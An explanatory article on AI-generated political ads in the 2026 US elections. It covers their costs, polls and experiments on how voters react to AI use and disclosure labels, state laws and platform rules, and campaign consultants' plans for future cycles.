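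How much an ad must raise to break even depends mostly on where it runs. With an average gift of $40, a $2,000 video posted for free needs 50 extra gifts. An ad with $620,000 of airtime needs 15,500, not counting production costs. All the gifts of under $100 that Pratt received in his best four weeks, whatever prompted them, would have covered only one such airtime purchase.

No campaign appears to have released figures like these for an AI-generated ad in 2026. Outsiders could start with public records, because ActBlue and WinRed, the main online donation platforms in federal races, report the date of every gift they pass to a candidate. A jump in donations on the day an ad came out would suggest that the ad helped raise money, though another event that week, such as a debate, could also explain it.

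## The case for stopping: voter dislike, damage to trust and the law

An AI-generated ad can leave a campaign worse off, despite saving it money, if the ad turns people against the sponsor. On a $1 million budget, the saving on production offsets a loss of only 2.8% of the ad's effect, or about one vote per 4,500 viewers for a typical presidential ad. If using AI loses more votes than that, the sponsor should have filmed the ad. On a $50,000 budget, the saving offsets a loss of one vote per 215 viewers, so the case for stopping is strongest for the large television buys that account for most of the money.

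### What voters tell pollsters

Voters say they strongly dislike the kind of ad that drew the most attention in 2026. The AAPC Foundation, a nonprofit linked to the consultants' association, surveyed 1,568 likely general-election voters. Whether or not the video disclosed the use of AI, about nine in ten called it "completely unacceptable" to use AI to "create a video of an opponent saying something they never said", as Shuham (2026) reports in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*.

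The wording describes a fabrication, so the result does not cover every AI-generated ad. For example, an ad with a talking raccoon does not invent quotes from an opponent, and the National Republican Senatorial Committee's March ad showed a synthetic James Talarico reading real posts aloud.

In early March, the Marist Poll (2026) asked 1,591 adults how likely it was that "political content generated by Artificial Intelligence (AI) will spread misinformation" about the November elections. Half answered "very likely" and another 35% "likely", with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The combined share was similar across parties, at 86% of Democrats, 81% of Republicans and 88% of independents. However, people can expect misinformation from AI in general and still enjoy a particular ad. Misleading information was also not their greatest worry. Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026)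 found that 26% named it as the biggest threat to safe elections, down from 35% in January 2020, while 33% named voter fraud.

In May, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 people directly how their support for a candidate would change if they learned that the campaign had used AI for materials such as websites, ads and canvassing scripts. In *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 44.7% said they would be less likely to support the candidate, including 23.8% who said much less likely. When the firm asked whether campaigns should have to disclose using AI to "write, edit, or generate campaign messages", 73.7% chose "Yes, always". But people often predict their own votes badly, and the candidate in the poll was hypothetical, with no party or opponent.

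Republicans object less to AI in advertising than Democrats do. Gallup found that 36% of Republicans view businesses' use of it negatively, compared with 59% of Democrats and 49% of independents. In a New York Times/Siena survey cited by FiftyPlusOne, 27% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats called AI itself "mostly bad". A Republican courting Republican voters therefore takes a smaller risk with a synthetic video than a Democrat courting Democratic voters.

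For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2026), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke surveyed 1,199 Americans in April 2024 about specific campaign uses of AI. Each respondent read descriptions of nine campaign tasks from a list of 15 and said, on a seven-point scale, whether using AI for each task worried them and whether it broke campaign norms. The table gives the share who answered above the midpoint.

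| Use of AI | Worried | Saw a broken norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fake grassroots posts on social media | 76% | 70% |
| Deepfake attacking an opponent | 72% | 68% |
| Deepfake promoting the sponsor | 72% | 69% |
| Writing | 63% | 55% |
| Harmless deepfake | 56% | 57% |
| Transcription | 54% | 53% |
| Deciding where to spend resources | 50% | 48% |

Respondents disliked almost every use of AI on the list. Even for transcription, which no voter would notice, 53% said that using AI broke a norm, only 15 points fewer than said so of a deepfake attack. Much of the hostility in these polls is to any AI in politics, and both parties would suffer from it if voters knew how campaign offices used AI.

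### How Democrats used the dislike

Late in the Texas Senate race, Talarico tried to use this feeling against Ken Paxton. Shuham describes an ad in which Talarico walks through a dim warehouse full of television sets playing Republican attack ads. He denies being a member of the Chinese Communist Party, denies supporting sex-change surgery for children, and says he does not need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another of his ads accused Paxton of selling off Texas to build data centres and carried the line "Made by humans, not AI."

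The data-centre ad linked Paxton's campaign methods to a complaint about AI that crosses party lines. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans and 63% of Republicans opposed building data centres in their area. Karthik Ganapathy of Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that wants limits on AI, told Shuham that many Americans feel they are losing out from AI because of lost jobs and automated refusals of insurance claims. An AI-generated ad gives an opponent an easy way to raise these complaints.

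Democratic advisers had already been urging restraint. Valentina Perez of the ad firm GMMB said the firm asks clients to consider whether obvious AI would undercut an ad's message. In summer 2025 the National Democratic Training Committee, which trains candidates and their staff, launched a course called "AI for Progressive Campaigns". The course, which more than 1,000 people have taken, advises against fake videos of opponents because they damage public debate and voters' trust.

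The same party uses AI freely where voters do not see it. Around 200 campaigns use CampSight, a tool from the advocacy arm of the progressive group Run for Something, to check how chatbots describe their candidates to voters and learn how to improve the answers. The fundraising firm Authentic uses AI to draft an appeal as soon as news breaks. It also tested its emails on synthetic donors, but stopped when their responses relied on stereotypes.

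Some Democrats also use AI-generated footage in their ads. Axios describes an ad by Harry Dunn, a House candidate in Maryland, that briefly shows AI-generated men in suits tossing golden basketballs. Democrats who boast that humans made their ads run some risk that a reporter will ask whether AI wrote their fundraising emails.

No public test shows whether Talarico's reply worked, and it had the drawback of using his airtime to repeat the accusations. Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project told Rogelberg that candidates may spend more time fighting misinformation than presenting their platform. A sponsor may be satisfied with a deepfake that viewers hated if its target spends a week on denials.

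### Whether disapproval costs votes

An AI penalty is the drop in people's opinion of a message or its sender when they know or suspect that AI made the message. The best recent measurement of this penalty comes from a study of chatbots. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) ran the same experiment with 1,800 people in the United Kingdom in February 2026 and 1,800 in the United States in March.

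Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or to persuade. The table shows how much the answers changed, on seven-point scales, when the description mentioned a chatbot instead of a person.

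| Outcome | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach is acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Outreach has a positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Will avoid such campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Outreach threatens my freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Willing to take part | no detectable change | no detectable change |

In the US, using AI hurt the organisation's image by 0.55 points, compared with 0.38 for openly trying to persuade. The harm from using AI was greater among people who already thought AI was risky. Yet participants were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to a person, so their disapproval did not show in the answer that came closest to measuring behaviour.

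These figures probably overstate how much voters would penalise an AI-generated ad. Participants read a plain statement that AI was involved, which most such ads do not include. They were also judging an organisation they already disagreed with, and a campaign loses no votes when its opponents think less of it.

In an earlier experiment, Jungherr and colleagues tested whether deceptive uses of AI lower people's ratings of the party responsible. In June 2024 they recruited 4,451 people, about a third each Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about deceptive uses by Democratic candidates, some read about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. Democrats and Republicans thought these uses broke a norm even when their own party was responsible. But ratings of that party did not fall significantly among its supporters, its opponents or independents,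 and further tests ruled out any substantial change.

This experiment is the best evidence against taking the polls at face value. If 45% of voters really turned away from candidates who use AI, some of that would have shown up in the results. The experiment is less informative about a small backlash, because 4,451 people are far too few to reveal a loss of one vote per 4,500 viewers. It also measured ratings of parties, which most people settled on long ago, and a little-known candidate's reputation is probably easier to damage.

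### What a label does to the sponsor

Voters can punish a sponsor for using AI only if they notice it. Disclosure labels are meant to make sure that they do.

Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested two of the labels that states require, Michigan's and Florida's. They showed online participants ads for fictional county commission candidates, with one of the labels or none. About a thousand people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Michigan's label says the video was "manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct "that did not occur". Florida's mentions "the use of generative artificial intelligence" without using the word "manipulated".

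In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen explains that when an attack ad carried a label, participants thought worse of the attacker and no better of the target. They lowered their ratings of candidates from their own party and candidates with no party, but not of those from the other party, whom they already rated low. The effects were small, partly because many people never saw the label.

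Talarico's reply ad worked much like a late label, telling viewers that the attacks on him were synthetic. On this evidence, the reply may have hurt Paxton slightly without repairing the damage to Talarico. The experiment also fits the party gap in AI spending. If the penalty comes mostly from a sponsor's own side, Republicans have less to lose because their voters are more forgiving of AI ads.

The AAPC Foundation tested labels on a mock ad for a mayoral candidate, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. One version contained no AI, while the other had the same script but used AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups saw each version with or without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

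Approval dropped sharply when the label appeared, even on the version made without AI. Viewers paid closer attention at that point and became more sceptical. Labels in large type reduced trust, while many people overlooked those in small type. Consultants have an interest in showing that labels do harm, because they have to comply with labelling laws. Still, the comparison shows that the label itself can hurt an ad that contains nothing synthetic.

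*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reported a different result. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each person saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, a label naming a human expert, or no label. The arguments raised support by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% range −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone who saw it believed it.

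Both kinds of result can be right. A written argument gives reasons that readers can weigh no matter who wrote it, and the policy texts gave readers no candidate to blame. A video of a politician speaking is partly evidence that the politician said those words, and a label removes that evidence. Labels should therefore weaken video ads about candidates more than they weaken policy texts, though nobody has published a test of this with the 2026 deepfakes.

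A sponsor can avoid most of the penalty by leaving the label out or making it tiny. The Senate committee's March ad of Talarico put the words "AI-generated" in the lower right-hand corner, in a font that The Express Tribune called easy to miss. In the Ipsos study of consumer ads, only a quarter of viewers could pick out an AI-made ad with some confidence. A generated crowd or handshake will rarely hurt its sponsor, but a singing Talarico in a dress can, because viewers can tell without a label that it is synthetic.

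### When viewers stop believing real footage

Some critics worry more that voters will stop believing anything than that they will believe a fake. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that the main danger of AI-made media is that bad actors can dismiss something real as another deepfake. A candidate caught on camera taking a bribe could say that AI made the video, an excuse that becomes more plausible as voters see more deepfakes.

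*State of the Facts 2026*, an AP-NORC poll conducted that summer, found that only 20% of Americans said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until proven otherwise. Ridout fears that some voters will decide to believe nothing, which would make it hard to vote based on facts.

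Damage to trust gives any one campaign little reason to stop using deepfakes, even though it is a good reason for society to want fewer of them. All candidates share the loss of trust, including those who never used AI, while the campaign that runs the ad keeps any benefit from it. Voters become just as suspicious if one campaign abstains and its opponents do not. A candidate with something to hide might even benefit from that suspicion, because voters could dismiss real evidence as fake.

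In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, Jungherr and colleagues found that 38% of those who had read about deceptive AI in campaigns supported a complete stop to developing and using AI, compared with 29% of the control group. AI companies have more reason to worry about that result than the consultants who make the ads.

A synthetic attack ad may also hurt its sponsor. FiftyPlusOne argues that viewers who distrust it may also doubt a later, more credible ad that makes the same claim. That would have been a danger for Paxton, because Talarico really had spoken publicly about God and gender. No experiment has yet tested whether a deepfake makes a later, real clip less effective.

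### Federal, state and platform rules

No general federal rule requires a label on AI-generated political ads. Shontel Brown, a Democratic congresswoman from Ohio, proposed a bill in October 2026 to require one, according to Gueorguieva and colleagues. Simulated or altered video or audio of candidates would have to carry the words "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol modelled on the copyright sign. Axios reported in June that Democrats wanted to make disclosure compulsory if they won Congress. To pass such a law, they would also need the signature of Donald Trump, whose administration uses AI imagery, or enough votes to override a veto.

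The states have filled part of the gap. FiftyPlusOne, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, counts at least 29 states with laws on AI in campaign ads. The law firm Wiley reports more than 30 in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most of these laws require a label. Gueorguieva and colleagues list 26 laws enacted by the end of 2025, of which only those in Texas and Minnesota are outright bans.

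Nearly all of the laws cover only deceptive content, and many apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. The Texas ban covers the last 30 days, so it could not have stopped the Senate committee's ad in March or the singing Talarico ad in June. Some laws also depend on the sponsor's intent. According to FiftyPlusOne, California required Spencer Pratt to label his AI videos only if they were meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters.

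Free-speech challenges have further weakened some of the laws. In California, a federal judge blocked most of a 2024 law on deceptive election content after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. Satire is the hardest case for these laws, and Bruce Blakeman used it as a defence in New York.

Meta requires election advertisers to disclose AI-altered content and keeps the ads in a public archive, and Google also collects information on AI use. Those rules apply only to paid ads, and many of the best-known videos of 2026 spread as ordinary posts. Meta and X also label some AI content in posts, but when Gueorguieva and colleagues checked 505 X posts with images that their detector had flagged as AI, they found no disclosure by the candidates or X. Television stations have less power over ads than platforms do, because federal law forbids them to censor a candidate's own ads, though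 they may turn down ads from outside groups.

The consultants' association, the AAPC, has the strictest rule. It says it will condemn and, if necessary, sanction members who use deepfakes in a campaign, even with a disclaimer. The rule covers only near-realistic imagery meant to deceive voters, so cartoonish attacks are still allowed.

### Whether the rules deter anyone

Rogelberg reports that more than 70% of the AI-generated ads on the Wesleyan researchers' October list had no disclosure. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for labels. Omitting a label can be legal, for example if the ad ran in a state with no disclosure law, ran outside the period the law covers, or did not deceive anyone. But the high share of unlabeled ads shows that the rules either did not require most sponsors to disclose their use of AI or did not deter them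 from leaving the label out.

The penalties are small compared with the budgets. The table shows some of the penalties that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite alongside $620,000, the average placement spending per ad on the October list.

| State | Rule | Main penalty | Fine as a share of $620,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | ban, last 30 days | up to a year in prison and a $4,000 fine | 0.6% |
| Utah | label | up to $1,000 per violation | 0.2% for one violation |
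| Oregon | label | up to $10,000 | 1.6% |
| New Mexico | label, last 90 days | up to $20,000 in total | 3.2% |
| Colorado | label, last 90 days | at least 10% of the ad spending | 10% or more |

Suppose a label reduced an ad's effect by 5%, which is an invented figure. On $620,000 of airtime, that loss would be worth $31,000. A sponsor in New Mexico would save money by leaving the label out even if a fine were certain. In Colorado, where the minimum fine would be $62,000, a sponsor would come out ahead by breaking the law if the chance of a fine were below 50%. The Express Tribune describes the state laws as largely untested, so sponsors probably expect a much lower chance than that.

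Prison terms could deter people whom fines do not. In several states, including New York and Washington, the candidate shown in the ad can also sue for damages, which could far exceed the fines. But prison and damages both require someone to win in court, and a ruling is unlikely before election day.

There is some direct evidence on whether state laws deter campaigns from using AI, but it does not cover video. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates before and after their state's law took effect, using candidates in other states to allow for the general trend. Across all offices, they found no clear link between the laws and the amount of AI text and images that campaigns published. Federal candidates used modestly less AI content under a law, while state and city candidates showed no detectable difference. The federal result could be chance, as it was one significant result among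 several comparisons, and the researchers warn that it does not show the laws changed anyone's behaviour. The laws also target deceptive content, which is a small part of what the researchers measured, so a law could have stopped every deepfake in a state without a visible effect on these figures.

The rules may be hardest on small campaigns, which have the best reason to use AI. BBB National Programs' *Before the Ad Runs* advises campaigns to check each ad against the rules of every state where it will run. A national group can spread the cost of a lawyer over millions of dollars in airtime. For a school board candidate with a $2,000 video, ten hours of legal advice at an assumed $400 an hour would cost twice as much as the ad.

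## What campaign professionals plan, and why one bad election may not change their minds

Most of what campaign professionals have said about using AI-generated ads in 2027 and 2028 dates from before the 3 November election. Later statements are hard to find, but more may follow when a trade conference on the election opens in Washington on 8 December.

The clearest plan came on 10 November from Trent Wisecup, whose firm FP1 made the game-show ad about Nancy Mace. Wisecup promises never again to write a big campaign's messages without first testing them on simulated voters. One of his panels consists of a man and a woman of the kind the candidate needs to win over, each with a job, a hometown and an AI-generated portrait. The plan is firm, but it covers scripts and testing, and he doesn't say whether he will use more synthetic footage. His statement is also partly advertising, since he stresses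 that nobody who copies his method will get his results.

Campaign professionals' predictions about AI are easier to find than their plans. *You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports on a Harvard event in September at which Doug Sosnik, who advised Bill Clinton and dozens of other Democrats, said 2028 would be "the first AI campaign". Sosnik expects campaigns to produce material much faster and more cheaply. Sara Fagen, a former aide to George W. Bush, said a campaign would eventually press a button and send 20 million people 20 million different campaigns, though probably not by 2028. Fagen is a data and technology consultant and would benefit if clients believed this. In the report, neither strategist says what their own clients will do.

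Axios reported that the National Republican Senatorial Committee had made more than half a dozen AI-generated ads by April, including a video-game-style ad about Democratic Senate candidates in Michigan. Its spokesperson Joanna Rodriguez defended the March ad depicting James Talarico by saying Democrats were "panicking after seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words", according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. She was defending a single ad and did not commit the committee to anything in 2028.

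The industry's forecasts about AI have a mixed record. Many practitioners expected a rush to adopt it before the 2024 election, but Campaigns & Elections' *Most Political Consultants Are Using AI, Study Finds* reports that this did not happen. Members of the American Association of Political Consultants were more accurate in 2025, when they predicted broader adoption in 2026, though consultants can make forecasts about their own habits come true. They also expected more predictive modelling in 2028, according to AAPC's *2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary* (2025).

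### What consultants tell surveys

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) surveyed 213 members in March 2026, eight months before the election. Of those members, 85% expected to use AI more in the midterms than they had in 2024, and 53% expected to use it significantly more (*Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting*, 2026).

| | Democratic consultants | Republican consultants |
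|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily (change since 2025) | 49% (+21 points) | 64% (+20 points) |
| Expected to use AI significantly more than in 2024 | 43% | 60% |
| Expect its future impact on campaigns to be positive | 27% | 59% |
| Expect its future impact to be negative | 43% | 21% |
| Want more government regulation | 82% | 53% |

The survey had only about 96 respondents from each party, so the margin of error on a difference between the parties is about 14 points. The difference in optimism is far larger than that, but the difference in expected use only just exceeds it. More Democratic consultants expected AI to do harm than good, yet their daily use grew as fast as the Republicans'.

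Consultants can use more AI without making more AI-generated ads. When the association asked members for the most valuable ways AI had helped, 38% chose drafting proposals and internal documents, and only 16% chose generating creative content such as videos and graphics. More than half said clients had asked about their use of AI, but the association concluded that clients were not committed to using or avoiding it, which leaves much of the decision to the consultants.

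The survey also asked whether specific uses of AI were ethical. One use, realistic audio of a candidate reading a quotation that had only appeared in print, was close to the Senate committee's Talarico ad. If the ad disclosed the use of AI, 48% of consultants called it ethical and 40% called it unethical. A year earlier the figures were 42% and 46%, so opinion may be softening, but a change of that size could be due to chance. Without disclosure, 76% called it unethical.

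A group of newsletter writers and consultants ran a smaller online survey of 68 campaign professionals before the election. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, published in Campaigns & Elections, reports that 74% said AI would be essential to compete in the next cycle or two, and 53% already used it to generate ad content. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be representative, and even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of 12 points. Their answers also don't show that they think AI wins votes. The most common use, at 77%, was to increase production, which can seem essential to a firm whose competitors are all producing more.

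### How little one result teaches

A consultant whose client has just lost with an AI-generated ad has learned very little about the ad. Suppose such ads either add half a point to a candidate's vote share or cost half a point, and the consultant thinks both equally likely. Suppose also that the national mood, the candidates, money and everything else make results vary around a good forecast with a standard deviation of 5 points. The client then finishes 3 points below the forecast. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the odds that the ads help are now

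exp(−3.5² / 50) ÷ exp(−2.5² / 50) ≈ 0.89 to 1.

The consultant's confidence that the ads help should therefore fall from 50% to 47%. Telling the two possibilities apart reliably would take about 200 such races if the forecast errors were independent. They aren't, because a bad year for the president's party hurts most of its candidates at once.

An ad's effect is at least as hard to isolate in a real race. In Michigan, a Republican-aligned super PAC used AI to put the Democratic Senate candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, in a fabricated family photo and show him playing a game with cards that referred to 9/11. Two days before the election, Haley Stevens, a Democratic congresswoman who had fallen out with El-Sayed over a different ad, endorsed his Republican opponent, according to *The brutal 2026 attack ads even rivals had to respect* (Kight, 2026). Nobody could separate the effect of the synthetic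 photo from the effect of her endorsement.

A losing party can also explain its defeat in many ways. In a post-election survey of 1,545 voters by the Republican-aligned Center for Campaign Innovation, more people reported hearing from Democrats than from Republicans on all 12 channels it asked about, from phone calls to personal contacts. Most of the gaps were only 2 or 3 points, but *A New Survey Tackles the Question* (Greenwood, 2026) also reports that 30% of respondents saw more Democratic content on TikTok and 13% saw more Republican content. Republicans who blame their losses on these gaps may want to use more AI in 2028 because it is a cheap way to make more videos and send more messages.

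Wins can mislead a campaign in the same way. Fagen told the Harvard audience that Bush's 2004 campaign had "very successfully" used data to find supporters and persuadable voters wherever they lived. Bush won, but that doesn't show how many votes his campaign gained by using the data.

Campaigns do respond to a backlash they can see. In Ohio, Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor, ran an ad featuring the estranged mother of his opponent, Amy Acton. Both parties condemned it, and Ramaswamy defended it before taking it off the air. One internal Republican poll found that Acton's lead had grown by 6 points after the ad ran. If that poll and the one before it had 600 respondents each, the margin of error on the change was about 11 points. The outrage was therefore much better evidence of a problem than the poll. If an AI-generated ad lost a candidate half a point without causing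 outrage, polls of that size would not detect the loss.

### Tests and the people who judge the ads

Campaigns could learn more from randomised ad tests than from election results, and Democrats in close races often run these tests. But if an AI-generated attack on taxes does better than a filmed attack on crime, the campaign learns which ad to air without learning whether AI helped. To find that out, it would have to pay to make the same ad with and without AI, and to test both versions on a much larger sample.

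A campaign would also have little reason to publish what it learned. Publishing a good result would help its opponents, and publishing a bad one would embarrass the firm that made the ad. Each campaign therefore has to learn mostly from its own experience, and many close down soon after election day.

The consultants who remain often judge their own work or each other's. On election day, strategists from both parties told Kight which of the cycle's ads they found most damaging, based on professional opinion rather than test results. Their choices included a conventional ad about a pardon that Pete Ricketts had voted for as governor of Nebraska.

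Wisecup says that Gemini, which he trained on his own award-winning ads, knows what the market rewards "with big statewide wins and prestigious awards". A model trained only on winning ads has no losing ads to compare them with, so it can't learn what set the winners apart. Awards are also a poor measure of votes. A Democratic consultant who helped judge the association's awards, the Pollies, reported in the association's survey seeing entries with falsified video of opponents. If such an entry wins, its makers can show the prize to their next client, whether or not the ad persuaded any voters.

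### Persuasion by mail and phone

Campaigns have kept using other tactics despite much stronger evidence against them. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, Kalla and Broockman estimated that mail, calls and canvassing had an average effect of about zero on general-election votes. Eight years later, 24% of the consultants in the association's survey worked in direct mail or print and 12% in telephone contact, and voters in the Center for Campaign Innovation's survey still reported mail and door knocks.

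Some of these letters and calls also serve to remind supporters to vote, and 44% of voters in the same survey received an early-vote reminder from Democrats. Consultants can also reasonably argue that some campaigns may work even if the average effect is zero. But campaigns kept trying to persuade voters this way even after 49 experiments, so they are unlikely to give up AI-generated ads after one election, especially since no test of the AI-generated ads in that election has been published.

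Voters' dislike of a tactic isn't enough to stop campaigns from using it either. Nearly two-thirds of voters were asked for money during the cycle, mostly by text. Only 10% had given to a candidate since January 2025, and 49% had never given and never intended to. Campaigns keep texting because a few donors can pay for messages that annoy everyone else. An AI-generated video posted for free can also pay for itself with a few donations.

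### Whether to copy a rival

Suppose AI footage adds 0.3 points to a candidate's margin, including the effect of any extra airtime bought with the savings, but an opponent who avoids AI can win back 0.5 points by attacking its use. The candidate then ends up 0.2 points worse off and should stop using AI. If the footage instead adds 0.5 points and the attack wins back 0.3, the candidate gains 0.2 points and the opponent should start using AI too, which leaves neither with an advantage.

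A rival's use of AI is therefore not in itself a reason to copy it. A campaign should use AI-generated ads if they win votes and avoid them if they lose votes, whatever its opponent does. The rival's choice matters mainly as evidence of what works, and a campaign that can't measure the effect of its own ads may give that evidence too much weight. The rival may be guessing too. When Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, was criticized for a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff, he told Axios that his team was "doing it just like the White House".

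In 2026 most Republican advertisers acted as if AI would help them more than a backlash would hurt them. Democrats mostly acted as if the opposite were true. Several Democratic strategists told Shuham in October that voters' concerns about the cost of living, corporate power and authenticity outweighed any edge Republicans might get from synthetic video.

Democrats also campaigned against the industry that makes AI tools. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about AI or about holding technology companies to account, and cites estimates of about $60 million in spending. It found only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep up these attacks, and it argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for the message without testing it first. The same reasoning would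 prove that AI-generated ads worked, since much more money was spent on them. Even a careful test of an ad against data centres would not measure how voters react to synthetic footage.

Each party's approach to AI ads could still have suited its own candidates, since Republican voters object less to AI. A Democrat who has campaigned against data centres also risks looking like a hypocrite by using them.

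### What would make either party switch

Michael Franz, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, thinks Democrats may come to find AI-generated ads too compelling to ignore, because persuasion often depends on "emotional punch" (Shuham, 2026, *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*). He was discussing a Republican super PAC's ad against Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, in which a synthetic Brown lingers at the end of a birthday party while the hosts wish he would leave. This is one expert's reaction to one ad, and the Swayable archive gives it little support.

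A Democrat who won while using AI-generated videos would probably do more to change the party's habits than an argument would. The Express Tribune names Gavin Newsom, the governor of California and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, as the most notable Democratic user of such videos. Newsom has often used deepfakes to mock Donald Trump. If he won the nomination, other Democrats could well credit the videos, even though his win would be very weak evidence that the videos had helped. A primary would be a hard test of the videos, however, because Democratic voters are the most hostile to AI.

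A criminal conviction might do more than a lost race to change Republicans' minds. In September, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a police report about a video from the campaign of the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick. It showed a synthetic Goodwin at a football game, cheering for a "brisket tax". A spokesperson for Patrick called the campaign's videos parodies and said it had published none of them within 30 days of the election, the period the Texas ban covers. The videos later seemed to have disappeared from Patrick's X account. A conviction over such a video would give consultants a personal reason to stop, which a client's defeat doesn't.

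Some Republican consultants might welcome a rule that bound both sides. In the association's survey, 53% of Republican consultants wanted more regulation, although their party made most of the ads. They may want only disclosure labels. But a campaign can want a ban and still make deepfakes until it gets one, because stopping alone would give up whatever advantage deepfakes bring. One Democratic consultant said in the survey that without real penalties, the side "most ruthless in making stuff up" would have an unfair advantage.

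### Where the professionals disagree

Campaign professionals disagree most about how much voters punish AI. In the survey of 68 professionals, 59% were at least somewhat concerned about a backlash, but only 12% always disclosed AI in material for voters. Katie Harbath, who helped run the survey, suspects that this concern is why so few always disclose it. Some operatives told Axios in April that most voters could now spot a fake and might decide its sponsor was dishonest. Julie Sweet of the consultants' association told Greenwood that voters' message is "Don't use AI to deceive me", a narrower objection that would leave room for obvious caricature. Rodriguez, in contrast, treated Democratic complaints about the Talarico ad as a sign that it was working.

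Campaign professionals also disagree about how much better the ads will get. Sosnik and Fagen expect large changes from faster production and more personal messages. David Naffis, whose company sells television advertising to small campaigns, warns in Campaigns & Elections that when production is cheap, campaigns are tempted to make too many versions and blur their message. He says commercial advertisers have found that the differences between versions depend mostly on how clear the message is. This is a trade observation rather than a published test, but it goes somewhat against his interest in selling cheap ads. If he is right, better video models will do little for campaigns whose message is unclear.

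Some ad makers care more about getting attention than persuading voters. In Campaigns & Elections' *Political Pros Weigh the Pros and Cons of AI*, an unnamed Republican ad maker says that AI-generated ads, good and bad, all "get attention". The ad maker thinks most press is good press and recommends the approach to little-known candidates for state legislatures. Valentina Perez of the Democratic firm GMMB instead treats a campaign's use of AI as part of what it tells voters when it asks for their support. Perez would have reason to drop a synthetic ad that won no votes, but the Republican ad maker would have reason to do so only when reporters stopped covering it, which may happen once AI-generated opponents are no longer news.
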